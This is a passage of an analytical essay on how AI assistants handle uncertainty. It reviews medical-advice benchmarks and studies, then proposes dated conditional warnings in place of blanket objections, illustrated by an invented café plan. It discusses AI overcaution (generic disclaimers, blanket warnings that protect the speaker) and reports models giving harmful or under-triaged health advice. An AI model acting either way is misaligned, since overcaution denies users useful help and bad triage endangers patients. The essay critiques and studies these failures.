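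Hua and colleagues object that a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step in this answer, and they would have preferred a reply built around the questions. The answer has the form of a conditional warning, but it has two flaws that the benchmark doesn't score. The first condition is too broad, because dizziness is new for most people who ask about it, and nearly all of them would be sent to hospital. The answer also doesn't explain, for someone with none of the other signs, how long dizziness normally lasts or when to see a doctor if it continues.

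GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are among the newest models in these two benchmarks, but companies have released newer ones since, so the exact error rates are probably out of date. The gap in the scoring would remain whichever models the researchers tested.

### Assistants that can book the appointment

Some assistants can now act for the patient as well as answer questions. Vatanparvar and colleagues at Amazon tested ten models from four families as primary care assistants in 1,200 invented scenarios. Each assistant had 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments, requesting repeat prescriptions and messaging the patient's doctor. Another model played patients with different personalities, such as a "stoic" patient who downplayed symptoms or a "confused" one who forgot details.

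The researchers illustrate the danger with two imaginary assistants that receive the same request for an appointment. The first books it without asking how ill the patient is. The second asks first, notices a possible problem with the patient's medicines and arranges an urgent remote consultation. Both use the booking system correctly, but only the second finds out whether the patient can safely wait.

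Real models often behaved like the first assistant. The share of conversations with acceptable triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Models frequently failed by carrying out an administrative request without checking for anything urgent. This is a kind of anchoring in which the first thing the patient mentions determines everything that follows. Services staffed by people make the same mistake, as in the remote care incident where a breathless man died before his appointment.

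A panel of models scored the conversations against 102 criteria, and its scores were within one point of clinicians' scores on a five-point scale 79–93% of the time. The panel had access to the patient's full story, which is an improvement on judging the reply alone because it reveals what the assistant failed to ask about.

An assistant with a booking system can also arrange planned follow-up, which a plain chatbot can't. But each test conversation ends once the simulated patient is satisfied, or after 15 turns, so the test can't show whether a patient would notice a warning sign the next day and come back.

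### What the model knows and what the user does

Simulated patients may also be easier to help than real people. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026), 1,298 members of the public in Britain each read a description of a medical problem and decided what might be causing it and what level of care to seek. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

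| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

Participants who used a model did no better than the control group on either task. The models could name a relevant condition in nearly every case, but the participants' answers usually did not include one.

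Information was lost at two points. Participants often left important details out of their first message because they didn't know which ones mattered. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer, perhaps because it appeared among several less likely ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

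CARE-Bench measures the first problem, since a model that asks for missing details depends less on the user to volunteer them. The second resembles what happens after a GP consultation, when patients remember receiving advice but not what it was. Users may not take in a correct warning if it appears in the fourth paragraph of a model's response.

Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated patients did not predict how real participants would fare, which is a reason for caution about the 88% in PatientAgentBench. However, the three models they tested are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, whereas someone with a real headache can notice it getting worse and would have more reason to read the whole answer.

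The study measured the level of care people chose after one conversation, but not what they would watch for or when they would change their minds. Adding questions about both would have made it a direct test of safety-netting advice.

### Fifteen thousand real conversations

Real conversations are hard to study because people seldom share them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. Of 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated each reply on the likelihood of harm, the severity of possible harm and the quality of the safeguards, then combined the three into a safety score from 1 to 7.

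The safeguard scale comes closer than any of the benchmarks to separating specific from generic advice. A reply gets 4 if it "acknowledges risks but vaguely" and suggests caution without details. It gets 6 if it gives specific warnings, clear guidance on professional help and a backup option. The top score of 7 requires emergency instructions, specific thresholds and plans for several outcomes, which is close to a description of good safety-netting advice.

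But the main results are for the combined score, and a reply with vague warnings can score well on it because the question was harmless. The safeguard scale also rewards urging the user to see a professional, which can be sound advice but doesn't by itself tell them what to check. Researchers could learn more by using the tool that Edwards and colleagues applied to recorded GP consultations. It codes whether each piece of advice names a symptom and gives a timescale, which can be done for written replies too.

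Between 21% and 26% of the health conversations in each country contained at least one reply that scored 3 or less, which the researchers call high-risk. The share was much higher for questions about symptoms (33–40%) and about existing conditions and their treatment (40–48%) than for general health information (8–12%). People who ask about symptoms, existing conditions or treatment also most need to know what would change the advice.

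One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations to see what was wrong with them. In 56, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious the problem was. In 61, the advice was wrong or harmful, or lacked a necessary warning. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease.

The judge then scored some of the replies again, this time with a summary of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk were now rated high-risk. For example, advice on fasting may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who mentioned a stomach ulcer a month ago. A GP would have the ulcer in the patient's notes, and an assistant may also have access to it, depending on its memory settings. But the researchers found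 that ChatGPT used such information to personalise the tone and content of its replies without adding the warnings the person needed.

These figures are a model's ratings of the risk, and nobody knows how many users came to harm. The participants were paid volunteers from a crowdworking site, mostly under 36. The researcher who checked the high-risk conversations knew that the judge had flagged them, and expecting a fault makes a reader more likely to see one. The check also couldn't find dangerous replies that the judge had missed.

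### Newer models and longer conversations

In all four countries, the high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, but that model accounted for few conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less often or keep conversations going longer.

Longer conversations could produce much of this rise even if the replies were no worse, because the researchers gave each conversation the score of its riskiest reply. Suppose every reply has a 5% chance of being high-risk, regardless of the model. A conversation with three replies then has a 14% chance of containing at least one high-risk reply, and a conversation with eight has a 34% chance. To show that newer models give worse advice, the researchers would need to compare individual replies to similar questions. The same arithmetic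 helps explain why more than half of the users in every country had at least one high-risk conversation.

For the user, though, a longer conversation is still riskier because there are more chances for bad advice. But it also lets the user report how the symptoms are changing, so the assistant can improve its advice. A GP rarely gets that opportunity after sending a patient home.

### The disappearing disclaimer

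AI assistants have become much less likely to remind people that they are not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put the same medical questions to language models from 2022 to 2025 and counted the answers that contained such a disclaimer. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 models to just under 1% for the 2025 models. For interpretations of medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

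This is a loss of caution in one respect. A disclaimer is a reminder that the answer could be wrong, which is the first item on the Oxford list. Without it, people may trust a fluent, confident answer more than they should.

But "I'm not a doctor, so please consult a professional" applies equally to a cold and to meningitis, so someone who sees it under every answer has little reason to take more notice of it when the illness is serious. An assistant could drop the disclaimer and still convey the doubt by saying which other illness is possible and which sign would point to it. The disclaimer count can't show whether the newer models do this, because an answer with a precise warning and an answer with no warning both count as having no disclaimer.

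## Whether an assistant can replace an uncertain objection with conditional warnings

An AI assistant that doubts a user's plan has much the same problem as a GP who doubts a diagnosis. It has heard only one account, it may be wrong, and the outcome will become clear only after the conversation has ended. If the assistant is confident that the plan is a mistake, it should say so. If it is unsure, it could borrow the GP's method instead of discouraging the user in general terms:

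1. State the doubt once and give the reason.
2. Say what should happen if the plan is sound.
3. Name one or two signs, with dates, that would show otherwise.
4. Say what to do if a sign appears.

After that, the assistant helps with the plan. The last three steps answer Neighbour's three questions, and the first follows the Oxford panel, which wanted patients to hear about the uncertainty. An assistant with no specific doubt can skip all four. "Starting a business is risky" is true of every business, so an assistant with nothing more specific to say has no reason to mention it.

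### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version is organised around five values, two of which apply directly to uncertain objections. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them, honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

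The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about people who may later regret a decision, such as sending an angry email. OpenAI wants the model to point out what the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) already aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. An August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

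Under *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document for its Claude models, users have the right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

Anthropic lists unnecessary warnings, disclaimers and caveats among the faults of an overcautious answer, along with vague replies and poor answers to medical, legal or financial questions. It also worries that if it trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, Claude might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. This is also a good argument against a blanket objection to a plan, because a general warning protects whoever gives it,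 however the plan turns out.

Both companies therefore want the model to voice a real doubt and then leave the choice to the user. In these passages, neither company tells the model to attach a sign, a date or an action to the doubt, and both let it judge which caveats are useful. The five conditions for a useful conditional warning could help it judge, because a caveat that meets them gives the user something to do.

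Published guidance is also a poor predictor of what models do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

### A café with nine months of savings

In this invented case, a woman with a salaried job asks an assistant to help her open a café on 1 March. After fitting out the premises, she will have £27,000 left. Her household spends £3,000 a month, so she describes this as nine months of savings. Rent, wages and bills at the café will cost £6,000 a month, and ingredients will cost 40p for every pound customers spend. She can leave the premises with a month's notice.

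A blanket objection might read:

> "This is a big financial risk because many new cafés fail, margins are thin, and nine months isn't much of a cushion. You may want to speak to an adviser before you hand in your notice."

The warning may all be true, but she probably knew it already. It isn't based on her figures, and it won't help her tell in June whether the risk has come true.

The assistant could instead work out how quickly she would use up her savings. The café and the household together cost £9,000 a month, and each pound of takings contributes 60p towards that, so she must take £15,000 a month to stop drawing on her savings. The café covers its own costs at £10,000 a month. The table compares a café that grows steadily with one that stalls at £8,000 a month.

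| Month | Takings if the café grows | Savings left | Takings if it stalls | Savings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | £6,000 | £21,600 | £6,000 | £21,600 |
| April | £8,000 | £17,400 | £8,000 | £17,400 |
| May | £10,000 | £14,400 | £8,000 | £13,200 |
| June | £11,500 | £12,300 | £8,000 | £9,000 |
| July | £13,000 | £11,100 | £8,000 | £4,800 |
| August | £14,000 | £10,500 | £8,000 | £600 |

If the café stalls, nine months of savings last about six. A warning tied to April's takings would be useless because the two cafés look identical until the end of that month. By the end of August, the owner of the stalled café has almost nothing left, so the useful signs are in May and June.

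The conditional version could be:

> "My one doubt is whether the café will cover its own costs from the first day, which it must for your savings to last nine months. If the plan is working, I'd expect takings of about £10,000 in May and £15,000 by September. If May comes in below £8,500, I'd suggest you start applying for jobs that week, while you're still trading. If your savings fall to £9,000, I'd suggest giving notice on the premises. The £9,000 would pay the last month's rent and leave you enough for about two months of household bills. I worked these figures out from your costs, so please correct me if any are wrong. Shall we start with the menu or the opening budget?"

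The May limit is £1,500 below the expected £10,000 so that a café growing a little slowly doesn't set off a false alarm. For the same reason, a GP shouldn't use the average length of a sore throat as the deadline for returning.

This version meets some of the five conditions better than others. The owner can easily observe both signs, one on the till and the other in her bank account, which is much easier than judging whether a baby is unusually drowsy. She can also take useful action, since she can apply for jobs while the café is trading and leave the premises within a month.

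The signs come before she runs out of money but months after she gives up her salary. The assistant could reduce that loss by suggesting that she ask her manager, before resigning, whether she could return by the autumn.

It is harder to tell whether the May sign should change her decision. Suppose 40% of cafés like hers fail, meaning they never support their owner, and May's takings would fall below £8,500 in 70% of the cafés that fail and 20% of the rest. Low takings would then raise her estimated chance of failure from 40% to 70%, and higher takings would lower it to 20%. The sign matters only if the chance of failure at which she would start looking for work is between 20% and 70%. If applying takes almost no effort or money, she should apply from the start. No one knows these percentages for her street, so the assistant should describe the May limit as a prompt to act early, not as proof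 that the café has failed.

The last condition is the most doubtful. By the end of May she will have worked for three months on something she cares about, and all her friends will know about it, so a number she read in February may not seem like enough reason to apply for jobs.

### A guarantee on a ten-year lease

Now suppose the landlord wants a ten-year lease at £2,000 a month, which her costs already include. The landlord also wants a personal guarantee, which means she must pay the rent herself if the café's company can't. She plans to sign on Friday. Everything else stays the same.

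The May sign now comes too late to prevent the largest loss. If she closes at the end of June, 116 months of rent remain, or £232,000. She would owe less if the landlord found another tenant, but she can't count on that. She also can't follow the advice to give notice when her savings reach £9,000, because she no longer has the right to do so.

Here the assistant should object directly before it offers any conditional warning:

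> "I'd urge you not to sign the guarantee on Friday. If the café closed in June, you could personally owe up to £232,000 in rent, and we won't learn anything by Friday about whether it will last. I'd ask for terms that let you leave with a month's notice, without the guarantee. If the landlord refuses, I'd look for other premises. I'd also have a solicitor read anything before you sign it."

This objection differs from a blanket one because it concerns one document on one day, and she knows which change would remove it. The assistant can be unsure whether the café will succeed and still be confident that she shouldn't risk £232,000 on it. Her situation corresponds to that of a patient above the decision model's upper limit for waiting, whom the doctor refers at once.

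A compromise that limits the guarantee to three months' rent may not be enough. Closing would then cost her £6,000 in rent instead of £2,000, so she would have to stop when her savings reached £13,000 to keep the same reserve of about two months' household bills. In the table, savings fall below £13,000 in June even if the café is growing well. She would need more money or a better lease for the conditional plan to work.

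She could also get an early sign of demand by running a market stall for six weekends while she still had her salary. The stall's takings would be weaker evidence than a café's, but she would have them before she signed.

The choice remains hers, and if she signs anyway, the assistant should help with the café without repeating the objection in every reply. It should also revise the warning signs and the actions to take if they appear, since the most useful response to poor takings might now be to look for another tenant.

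The assistant would need to know about the lease to do any of this. She asked for help with a café and might not mention a guarantee, just as a patient often leaves out a symptom that would change the advice. Asking "If you had to close in June, what would you still owe?" would probably prompt her to mention it. An assistant should ask something like this before giving a conditional warning about any plan, because the answer determines whether it is safe to wait for a warning sign.

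### If-then plans and stopping points

Psychologists have tested two parts of the proposal outside medicine. The first is whether people are more likely to act when they have decided in advance what they will do and when. Such a plan, in the form "if this happens, I will do that", is called an implementation intention. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of these plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of the people without one.

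Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) extended this to 642 tests in *The When and How of Planning*. Average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. They were larger when the plan had an explicit if-then form, when people were strongly motivated to reach the goal, and when they had rehearsed the plan.

The finding about form supports naming a sign and an action together. The finding about rehearsal suggests that the assistant should ask the user to put the plan in her own words, as in the teach-back question for patients. But in most of this research, the plan helps people do something they already want to do, such as exercise more. The café owner wants to keep the café open, and her plan tells her when to start giving it up, so the average effect in these studies probably overstates how much the plan would help her.

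Research on escalating commitment is closer to her situation. People who have put money or effort into a failing project often put in more, partly to justify the earlier investment. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several ways of preventing this in a simulated business decision. Setting minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if the product missed them, reduced further investment in the losing product. Judging people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out also helped.

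Later experiments had similar results. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997), managers were less likely to persist with a simulated product launch that was going badly when a stopping rule had been fixed in advance. *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) combined the two lines of research and found that if-then plans could help people abandon a failing strategy.

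A stopping point can also make people stop too soon. Chip Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, found that people who set a budget sometimes quit when they had used it up, even when continuing would have been profitable. Suppose the owner's savings reach £9,000 just after a month in which takings jumped to £15,000. Under the plan, she should give notice, even though she is no longer losing money. A better instruction would be to give notice unless the latest month's takings covered all her costs.

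These experiments make the proposal plausible, but the café owner's situation is very different. Participants in the business experiments were deciding about a company's money in an exercise that lasted perhaps an hour. The owner would be risking her own savings over several months, and her feelings about the café would be much stronger. She would also have received the stopping point from an assistant, and might not adopt it as a plan just because she had read it. The assistant should therefore ask her to choose the limit herself or to change the suggested one.

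Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example from the new Model Spec of OpenAI setting advance limits for its own models. Before arranging a business trip to London, the model proposes a budget of up to $4,000 and a time limit of 24 hours. It may not exceed these limits later, even if doing so would benefit the user. The café owner's limits are weaker because a person can decide that a limit no longer matters, while a software agent can't, at least if it works as intended.

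### Who remembers the deadline

The February conversation may be forgotten by 31 May. The user may have switched to another assistant, deleted the chat or turned off the assistant's memory. Even an assistant that remembers can't ask about May's takings until she writes again, if it only replies to messages.

The simplest remedy is a note for her calendar, which the assistant can write: "31 May. Were this month's takings under £8,500? If so, apply for jobs this week." The note includes both the date and the action, and she can use it even if she never opens the assistant again. If the assistant can send reminders, it should offer one and let her refuse.

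If she asks for reminders and later changes her mind, the assistant has to decide which request to follow. Clubic describes a related example from the Spec. A user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate dessert. The model checks once, then places the order if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for a child's class, the model doesn't ask at all, because the earlier instruction didn't cover those.

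thezvi considers this a valid option but thinks users should be able to bind themselves more tightly, so that undoing an earlier rule takes real effort. This would suit someone who knows that she will be tempted. It suits the café less well, because by June she knows much more about the business than she did in February, and some reasons for changing the limit will be good ones. The assistant could remind her of the original limit and the reason for it, and ask what has changed. If she still wants to continue, it should help. She could also give a copy of the note to her partner, who will be there in June and has a stake in the savings.

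### What the assistant cannot examine

An assistant can't visit the café, see how many people walk past or check that the landlord is honest. The person describing the costs may also want to go ahead and give an optimistic account of them. A GP on the telephone has a similar problem but can ask the patient to come in.

Conditional warnings partly avoid this problem, because the user makes the observation later and the assistant doesn't have to predict it. An assistant that doesn't know how busy the street is can still work out that takings of £8,000 a month won't support her. But a warning about June doesn't replace asking for facts she could supply now. The assistant should first ask for any that would change the advice, such as the terms of the lease, and should say which parts of its answer rest on figures it hasn't checked.

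Some doubts call for an inspection instead of a conditional warning. If she mentions a gas leak in the building or a ceiling that has begun to sag, she should get out or call someone at once, and giving her a sign to watch for would only delay that. The remote care incidents included cases of the same mistake, in which patients who needed an examination received advice about what to watch for instead.

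### Thresholds the assistant has made up

Language models can produce an exact figure whether or not they have a basis for it. A user could easily mistake "£8,500 by 31 May", which is a guess in this example, for a standard rule in the trade. If a made-up threshold is wrong, it may be worse than a vague warning because a user can follow it exactly.

The three figures in the café advice are not equally well supported. The £15,000 is calculated from her costs. The £9,000 depends on how long she would need to find work. The £8,500 is a judgement about how slow a healthy café could be in its third month. The assistant should briefly explain this difference so that she knows which figures to question.

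Even the arithmetic depends on its inputs. If ingredients take 50p of each pound instead of 40p, she needs £18,000 a month, not £15,000. If the assistant shows its calculation, she has a chance to notice a wrong figure. OpenAI takes a similar approach to personal information in the new Spec. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which the model compares job offers using priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours. The model has to show those assumptions and let the user correct them.

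When the assistant has no good basis for a numerical threshold, it can give just a date: "At the end of May, add up three months of takings and costs, and decide again whether to continue." This is closer to planned follow-up than to a conditional warning. It misses more problems because the user must interpret the results herself, but the assistant avoids claiming knowledge that nobody has.

### When warnings turn back into disclaimers

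An assistant can think of dozens of ways for a café to fail, such as the coffee machine breaking, a chain opening next door, the chef leaving or the council digging up the road. If it attached a warning sign and a date to each, the list would be much longer than a disclaimer and just as useless. ChatGPT's long list of warning signs for a dizzy user had this fault.

Two warning signs are a sensible limit for most plans. Both signs in the café advice are about money because most of the possible problems would eventually affect it. A broken coffee machine and a new competitor both reduce takings, so the owner doesn't need a separate warning for each. A generic line can cover the rest, as it does for parents: "If something worries you that isn't on this list, tell me what has changed."

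The assistant also needs to avoid repeating its doubt. If she asks for a menu on Monday, a rota on Tuesday and a logo on Wednesday, she will soon start to ignore a doubt at the top of each answer. Stating it once is enough unless the facts change, for example if she signs a long lease.

The assistant also shouldn't make a warning more definite than it believes is justified in order to persuade the user. Anthropic lists false urgency among the forms of manipulation that Claude should never use against a user's interests. A limit of £10,000 in May might frighten more people into looking for work, but the assistant doesn't believe that £9,500 would mean the café was failing. A user who finds this out will have less reason to trust the next warning.

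### Signs that users explain away

Suppose May's takings are £7,900. The owner remembers that it rained for two weeks and that the card reader was broken on a Saturday. She decides to count June instead, but then there are roadworks in June. Each explanation may be true, but her savings still fell by £4,260 in May.

The assistant can make a bad May harder to explain away by agreeing with her beforehand on what would be a good enough reason to ignore it. If she says she would ignore it only if the café had been shut for at least a week, rain no longer qualifies. The savings limit also helps, because blaming the weather doesn't restore the money. These steps reduce the problem but don't remove it, because they can't force her to act.

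The opposite mistake is to take the absence of a sign as proof of safety. If May's takings are £9,000, the sign hasn't appeared. But on the invented figures above, the chance of failure is still 20%, and with takings of £9,000 she still loses £3,600 of her savings each month. If she remembers only that she "passed" in May, she might sign the long lease in June.

The assistant can prevent some of this by saying what the first sign doesn't cover. For example, it could say, "A good May means you can carry on until September, but not that the café can support you yet." The second sign also helps because it still applies after May. Doctors face the same difficulty with red flags, and the best remedies they have found are also a generic line and a later review.

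Critics can also object that conditional warnings move responsibility from the assistant to the user, and they make the same objection when a doctor relies on an anxious patient. The objection is weaker when the user is planning a café than when the patient is a sick child, since the user chose the plan and will know more about it than anyone else. But it applies fully if the assistant uses a conditional warning to avoid saying something unwelcome that it already believes.

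### Disagreements about values

Some objections rest on values rather than predictions. The café owner will work every Saturday and Sunday, and her children are six and nine. The assistant might give more weight than she does to the time she would lose with them. That disagreement would remain even if the café were full every day, so no level of takings could settle it.

The assistant shouldn't disguise such an objection as a financial forecast. If it thinks she may not have considered the weekends, it can mention them once: "This would take most of your weekends with the children. Are you willing to accept that?" If she has considered them, the decision is hers. OpenAI's angry-email example supports this approach, because the model may help a person think about what matters to them but may not make the decision for them.

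She may still want a warning sign of her own. For example, she could decide to hire someone for Saturdays if she has missed more than two school events by July. The assistant can help her write this down, but she has to set the limit, because it reflects how much she values the time. If the plan would seriously harm other people, respecting her choices is not enough, and the assistant may have to object directly or decline to help.

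### How to test the proposal

Researchers could test this in a randomised trial with people who are about to carry out a plan. Plans to start a small business, change jobs or renovate a home would be suitable because problems often become visible within months. Each participant would discuss their plan with the same assistant, which would help everyone but add different advice in each group.

| Group | What the assistant adds to its help |
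|---|---|
| Help only | Nothing |
| Blanket objection | A general warning of about the same length as the conditional one |
| Conditional warnings | The doubt, the expected course, up to two signs with dates, and what to do |
| Conditional warnings and a reminder | The same text, plus a dated note in the participant's calendar |

The groups that hear no warning signs would be difficult to compare with the others, so the assistant should write signs for every participant before the researchers assign the groups, and store them where participants can't see them. The researchers could then check whether the same kind of event happened in every group and what people did about it. They should get this information from sales or bank records, with permission, because a monthly questionnaire about takings would itself remind people to check.

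Specialists would also need to read each plan before the trial starts. If a participant is about to make a commitment, such as the guarantee, before any warning sign could appear, it would be unethical to assign them to a group that receives no warning. These participants should receive a direct objection and leave the comparison. The researchers should still record what the assistant would have said to them, because giving a conditional warning when an objection is needed may be the method's most dangerous failure.

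Researchers would need to measure both the share of people who act within two weeks of a stored sign appearing and the share who give up although no sign has appeared. Without the second measure, a method that made everyone give up would score perfectly.

The assistant chose the warning signs, so neither outcome would show whether they were good ones. The trial should therefore also compare all participants after a year, including those who never started. They would report how much money they lost, whether the plan succeeded and whether they would make the same decision again. If blanket objections deterred people with the weakest plans from starting, fewer signs would appear in the group that received those objections, and comparing only the people who saw signs would be misleading.

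The harms to count are:

- sound plans that people dropped because of a false alarm
- failing plans that people continued for longer because no sign had appeared
- irreversible commitments that the assistant treated as safe to wait on
- time and worry spent on checking
- users who stopped telling the assistant about their plans.

Such a trial could be fairly small. Suppose a sign appears for 30% of participants, and 40% of those act in time after a blanket objection, compared with 60% after conditional warnings. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 97 people with a sign in each group. That means about 325 participants per group, or 1,300 in all, before allowing for dropouts. The comparable trial in sick children would need about 75,000 per group. Detecting differences in money lost would take more participants, since a few large losses could dominate the average.
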